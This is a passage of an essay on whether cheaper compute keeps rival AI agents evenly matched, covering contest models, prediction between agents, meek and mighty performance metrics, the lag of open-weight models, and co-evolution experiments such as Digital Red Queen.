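The line can also bend upwards. Liu and colleagues rated the leading human contestants in seven programming contests, each lasting 10 to 14 days, and found that later doublings of the time spent added more points than earlier ones. They take this as evidence that people kept learning about the problem. If AI agents learned in the same way from extra compute, a fixed ratio of compute between rivals would give the leader a larger advantage as both sides' compute grew. Cheaper compute would then favour the leader, as it does under the difference form.

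Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that in checkers and the board game Oware, AlphaZero's playing strength rose with the size of its network up to a point and then fell. The larger networks got better at late-game positions, which mattered little, and worse at important early ones. An owner can avoid this by using a smaller network, but then some of the extra compute helps only if it is used for something else.

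### When both sides play perfectly

A performance ceiling is the level of performance that more compute cannot improve. Suppose that the two Hex players each need 1,000 units of compute to play perfectly. Two perfect players who take turns starting each win half their games. The table shows the results as both players' compute grows tenfold at each step. It uses r = 1.25 for play below the ceiling.

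| Compute of the two players | Leader's score | Leader's relative bound | Other player's relative bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 95% | 5 points | 94 points |
| 100 and 10 | 95% | 5 points | 89 points |
| 1,000 and 100 | 95% | 0 | 45 points |
| 10,000 and 1,000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The leader's score stays at 95 per cent for three rows and then drops to 50. The weaker player's relative bound starts to shrink before that, because even unlimited compute achieves less against a better opponent. In the third row the leader plays perfectly, so the weaker player could win at most half the games. The ratio premise fails here, and so does the conclusion that relative bounds stay fixed. In the last row, neither player is bounded.

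The benefit of a larger network can end abruptly. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros found that agents' ratings rose in a straight line with network size until they were within about 10 points of a perfect player's. Earlier results may therefore give little warning that a lead is about to disappear.

How soon agents reach a ceiling depends on the size of the task. In Hex, adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. If both players get 1,000 times as much compute, the board has to grow by three or four sizes to keep perfect play as hard to reach as before. Javed and Sutton hold that the world becomes more complex as compute grows. If they are right, many real tasks grow along with the agents. In a task that stays the same size, such as noughts and crosses, agents eventually have nothing left to compete over.

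But a contest may stay uneven even when the models are close to the ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a contract that goes to whichever model performs best on some measure. If the measurement involves no luck, the model with slightly more compute wins every time until the two perform exactly the same.

### When agents choose how much compute to buy

A fall in price doesn't give anyone more compute until they buy it. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth V, compute costs w per unit, and each side decides how much to buy without knowing the other's decision. If the first buys a and the second buys b, the first can expect a profit of

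V · a^r / (a^r + b^r) − w·a

It should keep buying until one more unit adds only as much to its expected winnings as the unit costs:

r · V · a^(r−1) · b^r / (a^r + b^r)² = w

Hirshleifer sets out the same problem with the price fixed at one. When the two rivals are alike they buy the same amount, so b equals a, and the left side simplifies to rV/(4a). Each therefore buys

a = rV / (4w)

and spends w·a = rV/4. The price has dropped out of the spending.

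With a prize of $1 million and r at 1.25, each rival spends $312,500. That buys 312,500 units of compute at $1 each, or 312.5 million if the price falls to a tenth of a cent. At either price, each rival wins half the time and expects a profit of $187,500. Rivals spend the whole saving on more compute, because one that kept some of it would be less likely to win.

The rivals may value the prize differently. If r is 1 and one rival values it three times as much as the other, the condition above implies that it buys three times as much compute and wins 75 per cent of the time, whatever the price of compute. A specialist trading firm may therefore buy more compute than a bank with less at stake, but cheaper compute does not raise its chance of winning. Under the ratio form, the equal-gain premise follows from the rivals' own choices, provided that the price falls by the same proportion for both.

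For two equal rivals, this result holds only if r is at most 2. When r is higher, each rival's expected profit, V(2 − r)/4, is negative, so each would rather buy nothing. But if neither buys anything, either could win the whole prize with the smallest purchase, so the rivals cannot settle on any fixed amount. All the exponents measured in the games above are below 2.

This result also assumes that the prize stays the same. If cheaper compute makes a market more valuable, spending on the contest grows in proportion to that value. If performance has a ceiling, neither side has reason to buy more compute than perfect play requires. Once that amount costs less than rV/4, further price drops reduce spending.

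The same pattern holds with more rivals, though the amounts change. With n equal rivals and r equal to 1, each spends (n − 1)V/n², where V is the value of the prize. Two rivals together therefore spend half the prize's value, and ten spend 90 per cent of it. Contests among many unequal rivals are much harder to solve, and *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) notes that earlier work often assumed a few identical contestants to keep the mathematics manageable.

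Under the difference form, cheaper compute can start a race that high prices had prevented. If neither of two equal rivals has bought anything, the first unit adds about sV/4 to the buyer's expected winnings. In Hirshleifer's example, s is 0.04, the prize is 100 and the price is 1, so the first unit is worth just what it costs, and both rivals can buy nothing and share the prize. If the price halves, the first unit is worth twice its cost, and each side has a reason to start buying. At the original price, if one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, the first buys about 66 units and wins 93 per cent of the time, while the second buys nothing and wins 7 per cent of the time.

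## Whether an agent can predict a rival of its own size

Contest success functions describe how often extra compute wins, but not why. In trading, it helps partly because a program that can predict what its rival will buy in the next second can buy it first. In some mathematical models, a lead in compute brings almost no advantage in prediction until one agent is exponentially larger than the other, which contradicts the ratio premise that a moderate lead always brings a moderate advantage. In some games, an agent can also protect itself without predicting anything.

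### Why rivals are harder to predict than nature

A rival, unlike the weather, may respond to a prediction by proving it wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, gives an example. Someone wants to map a road that is still under construction, but the builders look at the map and then build the road somewhere else, so any map the person draws will be wrong.

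In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players could predict each other perfectly, both would win every round, which is impossible. So no amount of compute can make two programs predict each other perfectly in this game.

The most direct way to predict a program is to run a copy of it. If the rival takes a million steps to choose a move, an agent that also has a million steps uses them all on the copy and has none left to choose its own. A shortcut may exist for a particular rival, but no shortcut works for all of them. If the rival also runs a copy of the agent, neither program finishes, because each copy starts running a copy of the other. Doubling both programs' compute doesn't help, since each then has twice as many steps of the other to run.

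### The grain of truth problem

An agent could instead learn from its rival's past moves. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses about the rival's strategy, gives each a probability, and raises the probability of those that predict well. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that two such agents learn to predict each other in a known game repeated forever, as long as each agent's set includes the other's actual strategy. Play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The initial probability an agent gives its rival's true strategy is called a grain of truth.

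An agent that works out the best response to every strategy in the set it considers often ends up with a strategy outside that set, so it has never considered a rival that reasons the same way. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. If each agent considers only strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on, the best response is always another strategy of this kind, so each agent's set includes the other agent's strategy. But if the agents also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer in the set.

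Leike and colleagues' solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). Agents can ask it whether a given program will output 1 with a probability above some number, so they don't need to run copies of each other. The programs can use the oracle too, so one might check whether its own output is more likely to be 1 or 0 and then output the opposite. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random, which makes both outputs equally likely. Leike and colleagues used the oracle to construct a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy as well as the best responses of Bayesian agents that consider every strategy in the set.

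A program can approximate the oracle's answers but can't compute them exactly, and it can't tell when its approximation is good enough. The agents also need unlimited processing power, as MIRI points out, and they must all use the same oracle. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues filled gaps in the 2016 proof, but they concede that the assumption of a shared oracle is critical and hard to justify. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a more recent theory of agents that predict each other, also relies on oracles.

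Even a grain of truth may not be enough if the agents don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two agents playing matching pennies. One always shows heads, and the other repeats heads, heads, tails. The second agent wins when the coins match, so it wins two thirds of the rounds. Each agent is nearly certain that changing its habit would mean losing forever, so neither ever tries anything else. Leike and colleagues prevent this by using agents that explore, each of which picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts on it for a while, and then picks again.

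### How much larger a predictor has to be

Game theorists have exact results for a simpler kind of agent, the finite automaton. It has a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the rival's move determines the next state. An automaton with one state always makes the same move, while one with two states can copy its rival's last move. Players may choose their automaton at random before the game, but the automaton then follows fixed rules.

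Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, asked how many states a player needs to exploit a rival limited to n states. Suppose one player in matching pennies has 1,000 states and its rival has a million. The smaller player flips a coin 1,000 times, records the results, and plays that list over and over. Whenever the list restarts, the rival is in one of its million states, and that state determines how it will respond to the moves that follow.

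From any one starting state, each guess depends only on earlier moves, which give no information about the next coin flip. The chance of guessing at least 600 of the 1,000 moves correctly is therefore the same as the chance of getting at least 600 heads in 1,000 flips, which is less than one in 400 million. With a million possible starting states, the chance that at least one of them does this well is less than one in 400. The rival therefore almost certainly wins fewer than 60 per cent of rounds, despite having a thousand times as many states. Under the ratio form, a rival with a thousandfold lead would win 98 per cent, even with the low exponent measured in Connect Four.

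Ben-Porath proved that in zero-sum games in general, where one player gains what the other loses, the larger automaton's advantage disappears as both automata grow, unless its size grows exponentially with the size of the smaller one. If the smaller automaton has n states, having n² or even n¹⁰ states is not enough for the larger one to keep its advantage.

The rival can exploit the list only by remembering it. There are 2^1,000 possible lists of 1,000 moves, and an automaton needs a separate state for each list it has to tell apart from the others. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) proves that in matching pennies, also called odds and evens, an automaton needs roughly 2ⁿ states to win all but a finite number of rounds against every n-state automaton, and that roughly 2ⁿ states are enough.

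An automaton of that size wins by trial and error. It guesses what it is facing, plays the best response, and guesses again when it loses. In Ben-Porath's version, it has to guess the rival's complete design, and a ten-state rival has about 10²⁴ possible designs. Makarov reduced the number of possibilities to about 20,000 by having the automaton guess only how the rival moves while the rival keeps losing.

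In *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (2008), Neyman and Spencer found that a player with 1.999ⁿ states already comes close to winning every round against an n-state rival, so there is no sudden jump at 2ⁿ. They left open how well a player does with a much smaller exponential advantage. They also say that a player of unlimited size can reliably predict an n-state rival if the game lasts much longer than n log n rounds. Neyman has conjectured that even such a player cannot do so in much shorter games.

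In these results, the outcome depends on the logarithm of the larger player's size, divided by the smaller player's size, so the contest can change even when both players grow by the same factor. Ignoring smaller factors, a player needs about a million states to predict a rival with 20. If both get a thousand times as many states, the smaller player has 20,000 and the larger has about a billion, but the larger would now need about 2^20,000 to predict its rival. It goes from winning nearly every round to winning about half, and its relative bound grows from almost nothing to about 50 points. For two players of equal size, the relative bound is already about 50 points and stays there as both grow. Relative bounds therefore stay fixed for equal players in these results, even though the outcome does not depend only on the ratio of the players' sizes.

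States are a poor measure of compute, however. Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states, so a rival with 1,000 bits, enough to store about 125 characters of text, has 2^1,000 states. The state count also ignores the storage that the player with 1,000 states needs for its list of 1,000 moves. If both kinds of storage counted, a rival only slightly larger than the first player could record the whole list and win from then on. Ben-Porath also leaves out the work of choosing a strategy. The results show that a large lead in states can be useless, but they don't show this for compute.

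### Parasites that live by prediction

A smaller agent can sometimes predict a larger one if the larger one behaves regularly enough. In *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life*, Seoane and Solé (2019) simulated hosts that each use a string of bits to predict their environment, a random sequence. Every guess uses some of a host's resources, and every correct guess earns a reward. Longer strings predict better, but hosts that have them need more resources to reproduce. Parasites also have strings, but they use them to predict the host instead of the environment, and the host loses whatever they earn. Offspring can be one bit longer or shorter than their parents.

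Without parasites, short hosts did best in rich environments because they reproduced fastest. Adding a one-bit parasite that never evolved was enough to favour longer hosts, which are harder to predict. When the parasites could also evolve, both sides kept getting longer, and the difference in length grew steadily. Seoane and Solé stopped a run if the hosts outgrew their 50-bit environment, but saw no sign of the race slowing before then.

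The race started only when parasites took few resources to produce. When each bit of a parasite needed 9 per cent of the resources of a host bit, the parasites died out and the hosts shrank towards a single bit. At 2 per cent both sides stayed simple, and at 0.5 per cent or less the race began. Even then, complexity collapsed in some runs, leaving complex hosts with simple parasites for hundreds of generations before growth resumed. Seoane and Solé suggest that the two sides have to advance at a similar pace, since hosts that got too far ahead might kill off all the parasites.

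The model can't show whether an agent can predict its equal, because its rules keep each parasite smaller than its host. But it does show that being unpredictable can hurt an agent. Seoane and Solé let ten-bit hosts flip some of their guesses at random. This could drive out four-bit parasites that earned a moderate reward per correct guess, but it also made the hosts worse at predicting their environment. When the reward was high enough, parasites survived even on completely random hosts, so the hosts lost accuracy for no benefit.

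### Playing well without predicting

In matching pennies, a player can make itself unpredictable by flipping a coin before every round. It then wins half the time on average, even against a rival with unlimited compute. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies, each player has a strategy, often a random mixture of moves, that guarantees a certain average result whatever the other player does. This result is called the value of the game.

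Random play is a serious objection to the idea that rivals keep each other bounded. Extra compute gains nothing against a player that flips coins, so the rival's relative bound is zero. If both players flip coins, neither has any relative bound. An agent is then limited by the complexity of the game, meaning the compute needed to find and carry out an equilibrium strategy. Once it has that much, its rivals' compute no longer matters. Carrying out the strategy may take little memory. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) includes a proof that a player can get arbitrarily close to the value of a game whose situation changes with the players' moves, using a number of memory states that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

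However, playing safe can mean giving up profit. Wyeth and colleagues note that a rock-paper-scissors player who has seen an opponent choose rock most of the time may sensibly choose paper instead of randomizing. A trading firm that makes its money from other traders' mistakes has to predict those mistakes, and doing so may make the firm predictable too.

The guarantee also weakens when there are more than two players. Suppose two allies win a round if their coins match each other but differ from a third player's coin. If all three flip separately, the allies win a quarter of the time. If the allies secretly share one flip, their coins always match and they win half the time. The third player's chance of winning falls from three quarters to a half, even though it still flips a fair coin. *The Limits of Correlation* proves that, when players can recall only a limited number of past rounds,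 two of them cannot coordinate in this way against a third whose recall is much longer than theirs.

When the players' interests partly coincide, the best result a player can guarantee itself may be poor. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player that always defects guarantees itself at least the payoff from mutual defection, but two such players do worse than two that cooperate. Neyman and Spencer show that when large automata play games that are not zero-sum, many outcomes can be equilibria, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against an opponent trying only to hurt it. An exponential lead in size lets the larger player secure more and the smaller one less, but which of these outcomes they reach still depends partly on what each expects the other to do.

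Many games are also too large to solve. A perfect strategy exists for chess, but nobody has computed it. Programs play approximations instead, and a rival with more compute can find their mistakes. In Hex, the first player has a winning strategy, but Jones's results imply that a model that does not yet play perfectly usually loses to one with ten times as much compute.

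## Whether cheaper computing benefits all rivals equally

Cheaper computing benefits all rivals equally if they pay the same price for it and their budgets stay in proportion. But leading AI developers have raised their spending much faster than prices have fallen, and smaller rivals have rarely been able to match them.

### When one budget grows faster

Suppose the price of compute halves every year. Two rivals start with equal budgets, but one keeps its budget constant while the other doubles its budget each year. After five years, the first has 32 times as much compute as it started with, and the second has 1,024 times as much. The fall in price multiplied both rivals' compute by 32, and the second rival's increased spending multiplied its compute by another 32.

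With the exponent of 1.25 from Hex, the big spender is about 76 times as strong and wins about 99 per cent of contests. Even with the lower exponent from Connect Four, it wins 87 per cent. With the Hex exponent, if unlimited compute would win every contest, the steady spender's relative bound (the most its win rate could rise with more compute) has grown from 50 points to 99, while the big spender's has shrunk from 50 to 1.

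Two equal rivals can come to spend different amounts on computing if the prize becomes more valuable to one of them, or if one can't raise the money. A firm with more customers earns more from a better model, and a start-up that would profit from doubling its compute may still fail to find a lender.

### Access and performance

Cheaper compute affects both who can build a given AI model and how good the best model is. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) model both effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their model, hardware prices determine how many operations a developer's money buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations yield. When hardware gets cheaper or algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less, which they call the access effect, and a given budget achieves more, which they call the performance effect.

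In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a program that classified the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93 per cent accuracy. By 2021, it cost $5. Many more people could then afford that accuracy, but anyone who still had $1,000 to spend could try for more.

Pilz and colleagues follow three developers with constant budgets: a large investor, a smaller company and an individual. The large investor reaches each new capability first, followed by the company and then the individual. By the time the other two catch up to that capability, the large investor has reached more advanced ones.

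Suppose a large investor has a budget of $100 million, a company $1 million and an individual $1,000. Suppose also that better hardware and algorithms together make each dollar go 3.8 times as far every year, the combined rate used by Fogelson and colleagues. The company then matches the investor's present model in about three and a half years, and the individual does so in a little over eight and a half. These delays never shrink, because the ratios between the budgets stay constant. Access to any particular capability therefore spreads, even though the order of the three doesn't change.

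Pilz and colleagues name some exceptions. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so the leaders have almost no room to improve and others can catch up. Even then, a leader may keep its customers if switching is inconvenient. But in direct competition, a very small performance advantage can bring large rewards, as when one trading program is slightly faster than another.

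They also expect leaders to pull further ahead while their budgets grow faster than everyone else's. Investment in AI rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest developers. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

### The case for small budgets catching up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even a budget that grows exponentially faster eventually brings little advantage. By "meek" models they mean those whose developers or users have little compute. Their argument concerns loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. They use the formula

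L(C) = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is the number of operations used in training. No amount of compute removes the 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the rest by about 30 per cent, but the rest is smaller each time, so the same percentage cut achieves less and less.

In the main example, two developers each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations. Every year, better hardware gives both 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms let them do 2.8 times as much with the same compute. One developer never spends more than $1,000, while the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. The table shows the results. Its last column gives the leader's win rate if the two played Hex with the same ratio of compute and neither came close to perfect play.

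| Years | Leader's compute relative to the other's | Difference in loss | Leader's win rate at Hex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 46 | 0.20 | 99% |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 | over 99.99% |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 | over 99.99% |

The difference in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the ratio of compute keeps growing. But with an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the peak comes after about ten years.

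A small difference in loss can be hard to interpret, so Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95 per cent confidence, which model predicts better. On the figures above, this would rise from about 13 tokens after three years to about 220, the length of a long paragraph, after twenty.

The gap closes faster for people who only want to run a model someone else has trained. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of running a model of given quality falls by a factor of nine every year. Under that assumption, a user with a fixed budget can run larger and larger models until they can afford the largest one, which closes the gap.

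Their evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the best model priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had come very close to the best model overall. But when they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

Gundlach and colleagues make an exception for competitive games, where an agent can look for situations its opponent doesn't know, and a small difference in ability can decide who wins, as in a running race. They accept that a rival with exponentially growing compute might keep extending its lead in such games, at least until both sides approach perfect play.

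### Meek and mighty metrics

Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep their advantage, while Gundlach and colleagues expect it to fade. Both assume that better hardware and algorithms reach everyone, and they differ mainly over how much the leader's extra compute helps. Fogelson and colleagues, including Gundlach and both coauthors, showed in 2026 that this depends on how one measures performance.

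They consider metrics P(C) that change smoothly with compute and never fall as compute grows. One developer's effective compute is multiplied by a each year, thanks to better hardware and algorithms. The other's is multiplied by a larger number b, because it also spends more every year. Both start with C₀. A metric is meek if

P(b^t · C₀) − P(a^t · C₀) → 0

as the number of years t grows, for every b > a > 1 and every starting amount. If the difference does not vanish, the metric is mighty.

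On any metric with an upper limit, such as a test scored out of 100, the gap between a faster and a slower developer eventually disappears. The faster developer approaches the limit first, but the slower one approaches it too. The gap usually widens before it closes, and closing may take a long time.

A metric without an upper limit can be meek only if it grows extremely slowly. If P is the logarithm of C, the difference is t(log b − log a), which grows forever. If P is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm, the difference settles at log(log b / log a), or about 0.6 with the growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues take from recent data (b ≈ 11.4 and a ≈ 3.8). They prove that an unbounded metric is meek exactly when P(C)/log log C tends to zero, as long as its rate of growth with respect to log log C eventually stops switching between rising and falling. Few useful measures grow that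 slowly, since squaring the amount of compute adds only 0.69 to log log C.

The classification also holds if both developers' compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, but gaps on meek metrics then take longer to close.

Playing strength can be measured with either kind of metric. An agent's win rate against an opponent that never changes is meek because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. Its Elo rating is mighty because it rises with the logarithm of compute and has no such limit as long as perfect play is out of reach. The table again compares the steady spender and the big spender, with the price of compute still halving every year. The fixed opponent keeps the amount of compute that both spenders started with.

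| Years | Steady spender against fixed opponent | Big spender against fixed opponent | Gap in Elo rating | Big spender against steady spender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 85% | 151 | 70% |
| 5 | 98.7% | 99.98% | 753 | 98.7% |
| 10 | 99.98% | nearly 100% | 1,505 | 99.98% |

After ten years, the two agents have almost identical results against the fixed opponent, but the steady spender wins only about one game in 6,000 against the other agent. If both budgets had grown at the same rate, as the equal-gain premise assumes, the Elo gap would have stayed at zero.

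A better model's advantage in other capabilities can also be small on one measure and large on another. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work at regular intervals and wants as few errors as possible between checks. The other wants the AI to complete the longest task it can manage with tolerable reliability. Suppose one model makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps and a better one in 0.1 per cent. The first engineer sees a difference of 0.9 percentage points per step. But if a single mistake ruins a task, the first model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps and the better one about 693, so the second engineer sees a tenfold difference.

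Positional rewards, such as a contract that always goes to the best-performing model, depend on rank and fall outside this framework. Rank depends on every developer's compute, not just one developer's as a metric does in Fogelson and colleagues' sense, and a small purchase can move a developer from second place to first. If luck plays a part, win rates or Elo ratings can describe the expected reward.

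The relative bound is positional in this sense because it depends on the rivals' compute as well as the agent's own. The meek-models argument therefore doesn't support the equal-gain premise. It gives good reason to expect that developers with small budgets will eventually do most fixed tasks about as well as the leaders, but those developers could still lose nearly every direct contest.

### Prices and budgets in late 2026

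Hardware prices have been falling more slowly than spending has been rising. Fogelson and colleagues use an estimate that the best data-centre chips deliver about 1.36 times as much computation per dollar each year, doubling every two and a quarter years. They estimate that the compute used to train leading models grows about 4.1 times a year, so spending must have roughly tripled annually. After five years at these rates, a developer with a constant budget could buy 4.7 times as much compute as at the start. A developer that started with the same budget but tripled it every year could buy 243 times as much as the first.

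Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity worldwide has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the amount added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, which is slower than in 2023. An earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, from June (Epoch AI, 2026), reports that demand for tokens seems to be far outpacing the capacity to produce them. In a shortage, buyers who can pay in advance may get new chips first, so small developers may have to wait.

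Countries differ greatly in how much compute they have. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. This agrees with Dan Wang's estimate in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. Huawei's site in Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

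Some of this difference comes from budgets. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

Chinese developers also pay more for the same compute, because American export controls keep them from easily buying the most cost-effective chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for them. If that surcharge stays constant, halving the price of compute still doubles what both sides can buy, which is consistent with the equal-gain premise. A changing surcharge would contradict the premise, and AI Futures Project expects Chinese costs to get relatively worse if the United States closes loopholes and China relies more on its own chips. Those chips may also remain scarce,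 since Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's total output of compute at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give a rough idea of how far followers lag. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of the leading open-weight models on December 3 and looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached them. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

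These figures change with every release. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

The average lag between the best open-weight models and the leading models has been fairly steady over longer periods. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were three months behind on its index of general capability, or about 7 points. By May 2026, it put the average lag since January at four months and 8 points.

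How far open models lag also depends on the task and the benchmark. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a longer lag in hacking and related skills. *How far behind are open models* puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

Some measurements indicate that open models are gaining on the closed leaders. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute found that the gap in cyber capabilities is narrowing. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), open models are about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete, so the closed leaders can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. But task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones.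 If both trends continued, the open models would catch up in less than a year.

A steady lag is expected under Red Queen dynamics, but it is weak evidence that cheaper computing benefits all rivals equally, because few of these followers have constant budgets. On Fogelson and colleagues' figures, a developer that relied only on cheaper hardware and shared algorithms would advance at about 55 per cent of the leaders' pace. If it started level with them, it would be almost two years behind after four years. Developers who are only months behind must be spending more, using compute better or learning from the leaders.

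Training compute is only loosely connected to an individual model's capability. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Epoch's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released the previous July, is 86 times as high, yet the two models scored about the same. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 2.8 a year, they would explain less than a factor of two over those six months. The rest must come from how well each company used its compute, other differences in training, or errors in the estimates.

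### Advances that leaders keep secret

Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same amount of compute, much as a fall in its price would, but the developer can keep them secret. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023. Such advances now spread mainly through leaks, employees who change jobs and rivals who make the same discovery independently. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to estimate how efficiently a laboratory uses its compute.

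Hardware can be private too. Google, Meta and Amazon design their own AI chips. Some of these companies rent the chips to outsiders, but their own teams probably pay less and get them earlier.

Fogelson and colleagues agree that secrecy could slow the followers substantially, but argue that gaps on meek metrics would still close in the long run if some progress keeps reaching everyone. But even published advances may help rivals unequally. Fogelson and colleagues cite research finding that many algorithmic improvements save a larger share of the compute in large training runs than in small ones. A developer with a hundred times the budget would then gain more from the same paper.

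The leaders' advantage could also compound. Pilz and colleagues suggest that if AI models become good enough at designing chips and algorithms, the developers with the most compute could run the most automated researchers and improve their efficiency fastest. Cheaper compute would then widen the gap between rivals even if all their budgets grew at the same rate. There is little public evidence yet on whether this is happening. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index, scoring above the earlier trend. Bogaart and colleagues noted that AI's contributions to AI research could speed up progress, but called the score just one data point.

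## What self-play and co-evolution experiments show

Researchers test whether evenly matched rivals are still becoming more capable by letting programs improve against each other and then trying them against other opponents. In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, while in co-evolution, two or more populations adapt to each other. Capability often increases greatly in these experiments, but some rivals keep adapting without making lasting progress, and even a superhuman player can lose to a weak program trained specifically to beat it.

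### Measuring progress when opponents improve too

An agent that plays an exact copy of itself wins about half the time, however strong it becomes, so its win rate in training doesn't measure its strength. Co-evolving populations pose the same problem. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) points out that a steady success rate can mean that neither population is improving, or that both are improving equally fast. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, describe graphs of success against current opponents as "effectively meaningless" for measuring progress.

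Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a solution in 1995, while evolving simulated pursuers and evaders. They saved the best individual from every generation and, after the run, tested each one against the best opponents from its own and every earlier generation. They showed the results as a grid of shaded squares, which they called a CIAO plot, for "current individual versus ancestral opponent". If a population keeps improving, its members beat older opponents by wider margins, and the shading changes smoothly across the grid. If the two populations are cycling through the same strategies, diagonal bands appear, because an individual beats recent opponents but loses to some older ones. Biologists use the same logic in time-shift experiments on water fleas and their parasites.

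Published plots are seldom so clear. Of the 22 that Cartlidge and Bullock found, eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular pattern like tartan. Some researchers had read this pattern as a sign of cycling, but Cartlidge and Bullock produced it in rock-paper-scissors simulations and found that random drift could also cause it.

Beating past opponents is also a limited kind of progress. *Long-Term Progress* distinguishes it from global progress, which researchers can measure with opponents from other runs of the same experiment, human players or human-written programs. Even then, counting wins may not settle which of two agents is better. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) gives the example of a strategy that beats 499 of 500 opponents and another that beats 498. The first ranks higher, even if it always loses to the second.

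### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game. The programs, called warriors, share a memory of 8,000 cells, and the last one running wins. The simulator executes one instruction from each warrior in turn. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, including its own code and its opponent's. One instruction, DAT, stops any process that executes it, so some warriors scatter DATs throughout the memory. Others copy themselves to many places or search for the opponent before attacking.

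The algorithm starts with a single warrior, w₀. In the first round it searches for a warrior that beats w₀, in the second for one that does well in a battle with both of its predecessors, and so on. Round t therefore looks for

w_t = the warrior w with the highest expected Fitness(w; w₀, …, w_(t−1))

At every step of a battle, the warriors still running split a fixed number of points equally, so a warrior earns more by surviving and by eliminating others. Each round's champion stays fixed after the round ends.

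The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, supplies the mutations. It is given a short manual for Core War's programming language and an existing warrior, and is told to make changes that might improve the warrior. Whether the new version survives depends on its results in simulated battles. The search sorts warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best of each type, which gives unusual designs time to become good ones. When Kumar and colleagues removed this sorting, the search found worse warriors. Larger language models made no significant difference in early tests.

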